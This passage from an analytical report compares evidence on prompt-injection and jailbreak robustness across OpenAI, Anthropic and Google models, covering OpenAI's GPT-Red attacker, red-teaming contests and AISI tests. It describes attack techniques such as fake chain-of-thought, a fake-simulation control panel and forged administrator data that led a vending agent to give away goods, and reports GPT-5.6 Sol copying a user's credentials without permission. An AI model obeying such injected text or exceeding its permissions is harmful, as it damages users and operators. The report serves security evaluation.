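Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to learn. Starting from a smaller GPT-5-series model, they trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a language model with fixed weights, a similar model that could test its drafts, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to direct injections.

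This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in any of the developers' reports, but its test favours the defender that did better, which had practised against a trained attacker. OpenAI measures robustness with six collections of direct injections, and five of them came wholly or partly from earlier runs with trained attackers, so that defender was more likely to have met similar attacks. The sixth, Tensor Trust, contains attacks that people wrote for an online game, but the results for this comparison average all six collections.

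Training both the attacker and the defender also produced a better attacker. Its later versions were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking defenders from every stage of training. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating the defender it trained against, but it did worse against others and was more likely to repeat itself.

For the full version, OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained with roughly as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. OpenAI describes this as the largest documented training run devoted to the safety of a language model, and few other developers could afford a run of that size.

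GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary for the public, reports that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a 2025 injection contest, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. Part of the difference comes from GPT-Red's ability to try out drafts. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when limited to one attack, and much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

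In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent its attack, with invented data that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new product worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order. This supports the argument, made in the re-tests of published defences, that attackers who cannot watch their target can often practise on a copy.

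### Results over the GPT-5 series

The continuous loop of attack and retraining took place between GPT-Red and its practice opponents. Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack in a set succeeded against a defender model. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half, so that the test would be harder than the training. They also excluded from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out tests, and 89% in the best case.

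Training on weak attacks helps against stronger ones, and training on email and web tasks helps with programming. This is better evidence than a random split would give. But the strong attacks came from the same attacker as the weak ones, so the test covers harder attacks and new settings but not new techniques. The ranking also reflects one defender's weaknesses, and weaknesses differed between models in the experiment with nine defenders.

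The table shows the main results for GPT-5.6. OpenAI ran the contest scenarios without the product's additional safeguards, so those attacks probably succeeded more often than they would in practice.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Relation to its training | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Same attacker | 0.05% |
| Contest entrants' injections, replayed | Written by people, held out | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
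| GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Same attacker, new scenarios | under 4% |
| Collected fake chain-of-thought attacks | Earlier attacker of the same kind | 4.1% |
| Stronger half, new datasets and programming tasks | Same attacker, harder attacks or new settings | 11% to almost 50% |

The same model can therefore appear nearly perfect or seriously vulnerable. Some of the failures in the last row may come from ambiguous tasks and grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can stop any model from reaching a perfect score. Successful direct injections are also not always serious. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the rules banned special symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation. Another attacker tried to make the model miscount brackets by asking for a deeply nested data file.

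The largest improvement over successive models was against fake chain-of-thought attacks. According to OpenAI, these attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards.

The system card for GPT-5.6 gives a longer series of results, using known attacks. OpenAI tested *connectors*, which let a model read services such as email. It also tested web search and calls to other tools, using similar but stronger attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted. Terra and Luna are cheaper models from the same release as Sol.

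| Model | Connectors | Search and tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

Scores on the connector test were already near the maximum by GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the system card, gives results only for that test. The new version of Sol scored 100.0%. The update omits the harder test, which the July version still failed 9% of the time. These figures end with GPT-5.6, so they do not show whether the protection lasted into the GPT-6 models.

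OpenAI's two accounts disagree about when it began this kind of training. Wallace and colleagues write that earlier versions of GPT-Red supplied attacks for every production model since GPT-5.2, but according to the public summary, this began with GPT-5.3. The difference matters because resistance on the connector test jumped from 64.9% to 97.1% with GPT-5.2. If the paper is right, the jump coincides with the first use of a trained attacker, but if the summary is right, most of the improvement on that test came from something else.

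GPT-5.1 is the last model that both accounts place before the change. Wallace and colleagues use it as their baseline and note that it had already been trained substantially for robustness, though not against a strong automated attacker.

### The Claude system cards

The effect of repeated attempts is clearest in Anthropic's figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan that used very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

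If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time and a hundred more than 99%. In fact, a hundred attempts succeeded in only 63% of cases, so some targets must have been much harder to break than others. Publishing only the 4.7% figure would make the model look far safer against a persistent attacker than it is, but extrapolating from that figure by assuming independence would overstate the risk.

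A weakness can remain after it has been published. VentureBeat describes an injection attack that worked on Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, two weeks before the release of Opus 4.6. The attack also worked when Cowork ran on Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported in its system card that persistent attackers succeeded more than half the time.

Later models resisted attacks better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 appeared in May, about two months before the one for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan prompt injection test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's own browser agent, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

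The article's title overstates the evidence. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, even if the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will meet. The scenarios also cover only the attacks that Anthropic's testers tried. A 2% rate would still mean many failures for an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day, though few of those pages will contain an attack as good as the testers'.

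Attacks may well have become much harder in the months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, but their figures of 33.6% and 2.0% do not establish how much harder. The two tests allowed different numbers of attempts, and the Opus 4.5 test used attacks chosen for their strength. Anthropic changed its tests for smaller models too. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injections better than Sonnet 4.6, an assessment based partly on a new benchmark.

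The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a failure that Damianakis and Psounis also describe. Anthropic had trained the model to recognise injections in tool results. Early snapshots (versions saved partway through development) then became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that the user had pasted into the conversation.

A likely explanation is that the model learned where injections appear as well as what they look like. If every injection in training sits in a tool's output, the position is a reliable clue, and text from anywhere else seems safer. People often paste emails and web pages into chatbots, so the gap mattered in practice. SecAlign's training always put the injection in the same place, which caused a similar fault on a smaller scale.

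A developer who had tested only tool results would have seen steady improvement throughout and missed this fault, which a test of a different channel revealed. The Opus 5.5 system card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and Anthropic uses adaptive attackers for its coding and computer-use tests. But an adaptive attacker that could write only to tool results would also have missed the fault.

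### Causes of the improvement

All three series show the same trend, but none shows that adversarial training caused it, because the model, its training and its safeguards changed together. Google describes adversarial training as one part of a strategy with several layers, and Damianakis and Psounis list classifiers, policy checks and user confirmation among the measures that large developers add on top of the model. A test of a finished product measures the combined effect of all these defences.

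Testing the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did in the contest scenarios, rules out one of these explanations. Another is that more capable models are harder to fool, but OpenAI's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. On the harder injection test, the cheaper Terra resisted slightly more attacks than Sol, and even Luna, the cheapest of the three, did far better than GPT-5.4.

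In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. The tests use attackers that adapt over a long conversation, and again leave out the product's outer safeguards. If greater capability made a model robust in general, resistance to jailbreaks should have risen along with resistance to injections. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on injections, so the results fit the view that models improve mainly against the kinds of attack they are trained on. They do not prove it, because OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional and is still revising the test, and jailbreaks may just be a harder problem.

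OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become robust to injections by doing less. It reports that ordinary abilities were unaffected and that tests for unnecessary refusals found no sign that the model refused legitimate requests by default. This is a better outcome than in most of the experiments on small models. However, in simulated internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted. In one case it searched for login credentials on a user's computer and copied them to another machine without permission. No attacker was involved, so an agent with this tendency needs outside limits on its permissions even if it reliably ignores injections.

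A further problem is that the comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 favours the newer model in two ways. GPT-Red trained by attacking OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5, so it had learned their weaknesses. GPT-5.6 was then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The 0.05% figure shows that GPT-5.6 had learned to resist this particular attacker, but the defended Go programs had also learned to resist a particular attacker and still lost to retrained attackers.

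In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its drafts, which makes the result of under 4% more convincing than one obtained by replaying old attacks. But revising a draft is a weaker form of adaptation than further training. A fairer test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and measure how often it succeeds.

OpenAI intends to do something like this, and hopes for a cycle in which each more robust model provides a better opponent for the next attacker, whose attacks then improve the following model. A practical obstacle is that an attacker learns little when it rarely succeeds. Suppose it learns by comparing attempts in groups of eight, as in the reinforcement-learning formula given earlier. At a success rate of 0.05%, only about 0.4% of the groups would contain a success, and the attacker would learn nothing from the rest. Including older and weaker defenders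 lets the attacker keep earning some rewards, but also steers it towards weaknesses that the newest model no longer has.

OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red private to stop criminals from using it, but this means outsiders cannot run the test and the company is the only judge of its own main result. Attackers with no link to the developer avoid the problem of shared training data. Damianakis and Psounis ran such attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, and the attackers broke few scenarios. However, the researchers did not run them on older Claude models, so the result cannot show a trend.

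The scores a developer reports for its older models can change. In its system cards, OpenAI compares each new model with the latest versions of its predecessors, which may differ from the versions it first released. It also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should not compare scores from different cards. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to find faults in the software that was evaluating Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. A mistake that the model missed could have affected its own score.

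These series show only what happens when a developer repeats robustness training for each new model. OpenAI supplied new attacks for each release, so its figures are evidence that a developer with enough computing power can keep improving a line of models. They do not show how much protection would remain if the company skipped the training once. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train an extra version of the next model without injections and attack both versions with the same newly trained attacker, which would be an expensive experiment on a model that nobody intends to sell.

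## Public contests and outside tests

A developer's private attacker finds only the weaknesses it has learned to look for, and developers mostly test their own models. In an open contest, hundreds of people who had no part in the training attack several companies' models in the same scenarios. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, recommend contests because real attackers keep changing their methods, while many models now resist fixed sets of known attacks.

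### The 2025 agent contest

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with AISI as its main sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. Code names hid the models' identities. In each of 44 scenarios, entrants tried to make the agent break a rule, for example by revealing another patient's medical records or deleting a user's calendar. In some scenarios they could talk to the agent directly, and in others they could plant text in something the agent would read.

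About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario. The table gives the success rate per chat for some of the models (Gray Swan, 2025).

| Model | Successful attacks per chat |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.85% |
| GPT-4o | 2.41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.58% |
| Command R | 3.72% |
| o3-mini | 4.23% |
| o3-mini, more reasoning | 4.75% |
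| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.49% |

Five entrants tied for first place with 924 unique breaks each. The identical totals suggest that a unique break means a distinct pair of model and scenario. If so, each entrant broke about 95% of the 968 possible pairs. One skilled person could apparently break almost every pair in this contest, whereas the perfect human score in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues came from pooling many people's attempts.

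Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One replayed attack per scenario worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke most models in nearly all scenarios. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. One template, in which only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

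Attacks using planted text had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct chat. These averages must use a different count of attempts from the table, where no model's rate exceeds 6.49%.

### Injections that the user does not notice

Gray Swan's next large agent contest, in late 2025, covered only indirect injections. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the entrant controls the text of a marketing email. A successful injection makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary.

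The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The table lists the models for which they give a figure.

| Model | Success per attempt in the contest | Success of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | no figure |
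| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | no figure |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not in the contest | 16% |
| Nova 1 Premier | no figure | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | no figure | 53% |

Attacks transferred mainly from robust models to weaker ones. The 44 replayed attacks from Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks from Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues had seen the same pattern. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected on weak ones will therefore learn very little. An attacker who can break the strongest model has a good chance of breaking the others.

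The most widely effective template told the agent it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. A single entrant wrote all 63 near-identical versions, which worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, fake chain-of-thought attacks had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. OpenAI's GPT-Red also discovered this type of attack.

Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed in every scenario they faced. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly across the scenarios and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, Opus 4.5 would have failed in about 30 scenarios, so its weaknesses were concentrated in certain tasks. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that entrants were running out of attacks.

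### Size, capability and release date

Larger models were not reliably safer in the agent contest. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o but did slightly worse, and Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the much smaller Command R. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little but not o3-mini. Zou and colleagues also found little or no correlation between a model's release date and its robustness.

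Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but this was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the contest could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

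A model's developer seems to matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini. Even Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three Claude models, had an attack success rate of only 1.3%. Dziemian and colleagues attribute such differences to training. This is plausible, but a contest between finished models cannot isolate the cause. Training a model against injections also does not guarantee robustness. Meta SecAlign, which had such training, was one of the open-weight models, and these were generally less robust.

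### Defences that respond to earlier attempts

*Gandalf the Red*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2025, used an online game to collect 279,000 attacks from players trying to trick a language model. The researchers also gathered data from harmless use. Their framework, D-SEC, treats attackers and honest users separately over several messages. It combines security and usefulness in a single quantity that a developer can maximise.

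Tests that follow whole conversations can evaluate *adaptive defences*, which take a user's earlier attempts into account. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of honest messages. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of getting through at least once. If the system closes the session after three blocked messages, this chance falls to 27%, because the attacker must succeed within the first three attempts. An honest user who sends 20 messages has about a one in 1,000 chance of losing the session.

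These figures depend on mistakes being independent and on the attacker being unable to open a new account. An honest user whose work often looks suspicious, such as a security researcher, would lose sessions far more often. The method also suits jailbreaks better than indirect injections. When an attack arrives by email, closing the session cuts off the victim, and the attacker can send another email.

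The study found that adaptive defences, several layers of defence, and restricting an application to a narrow purpose were all effective. It also found that defences built into the model, such as extra instructions in its prompt, can make a product less useful even when they block no requests. A developer who counts only refusals will therefore underestimate the harm to honest users.

### Hours of expert work

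A success rate is a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. AISI measures that effort by timing its own experts as they search for a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing, and AISI had listed no newer edition by late November 2026.

The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from about 10 minutes to about 7 hours between two models released six months apart, a 40-fold increase according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The experts still found one for every system they tested.

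The improvement is uneven even within one model. In a talk (*State of Jailbreaks*), AISI's Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies attributes the gains to developers' effort and investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, and finds only a weak link with capability (*R*² = 0.097). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the same explanation from AISI's report. Davies also helped write both contest papers, so his view is not fully independent of them.

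The 40-fold figure compares only two models, and the time experts need depends on their tools as well as the defence. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool might need far less expert time than the 2025 figures suggest.

### The same attacker for several models

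Contest entrants choose which models to attack, so some models get more attention than others. An automated attacker can attack each model the same number of times. Gray Swan trained one, called Shade, partly on techniques from its contests. Anthropic used Shade to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Shade test of Beam, an open-weight model released in November. The injection test used 85 recorded agent tasks, and Shade could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade found a working attack in most scenarios. In Reflection AI's own test, which planted one fixed message in a version of AgentDojo, the attack succeeded 3.1% of the time, or 0.3% with a warning in the prompt.

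Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacker against Claude models, so Reflection AI advises caution in comparing models. The training could bias comparisons in either direction. Shade may be tuned to Claude's particular weaknesses, which would make Claude look worse than other models. But attacks that succeeded against Claude in the injection contest also worked well against other models, so training against a robust model may have made Shade a stronger attacker in general.

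The research group FAR.AI instead estimates what a jailbreak costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July test of the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 before its release, but that does not directly contradict this result, because AISI's testers had extra information and OpenAI was still changing the safeguards.

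### How the rules affect the results

Prizes influence what entrants look for. Gray Swan's agent contest paid for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model. Paying for quantity encourages people to reuse one reliable trick, and reinforcement learning has a similar effect on automated attackers. Prizes for first breaks encourage entrants to attack models that are harder to break. The rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* also set aside $10,000 for finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused.

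A contest with many entrants may not produce an equally wide range of ideas. In the injection contest, the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Entrants could also test an attack privately before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submitted ones, and an attack that worked but was never submitted counted as a failure.

Some successes in the agent contest exploited the judging. One scenario required entrants to make an agent use French, which its instructions forbade. An entrant asked it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times, and the automated judge accepted the result. Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge when they chose attacks to replay.

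The injection contest made the attacker's job easier than usual. Entrants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, and Gray Swan asked developers to turn off their outer filters. But entrants could plant only one piece of text and the agent took only one turn, so the contest left out attacks that build up gradually.

Developers that sponsor a contest receive its attacks and can train on them, so a good score on reused scenarios may partly reflect that training. Gray Swan held more rounds of the injection contest between early 2026 and August, and planned new scenarios for each. New scenarios avoid this problem, but they make it hard to tell whether a lower attack success rate comes from better models or harder tasks.

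### Comparison with developers' own figures

Like the developers' figures, the contest results show that the best models have improved. The lowest attack success rate fell from 1.47% in the agent contest to 0.5% in the injection contest, and entrants failed to break Opus 4.5 in most scenarios. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the tasks differed and entrants made about 110,000 attempts on the best model in the agent contest, nine times as many as on Opus 4.5.

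In Google's tests, training Gemini 2.5 against injections reduced attack success by about 47% on average. But when Zou and colleagues replayed contest attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, they saw no such improvement over other Gemini models, and it then had the highest attack success rate in the injection contest. The training may not have carried over because it mainly covered injections that try to extract sensitive information, while contest entrants also had many other goals.

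The replayed injections succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This supports Google's claim of progress, but the comparison favours the newer model because 344 of the attacks were taken from entrants' successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than from any other model.

The GPT models were among the more robust in the injection contest, but GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in most of the contest scenarios that OpenAI reran. A model can therefore do well against hundreds of human attackers and still be very vulnerable to an attacker trained against similar models.
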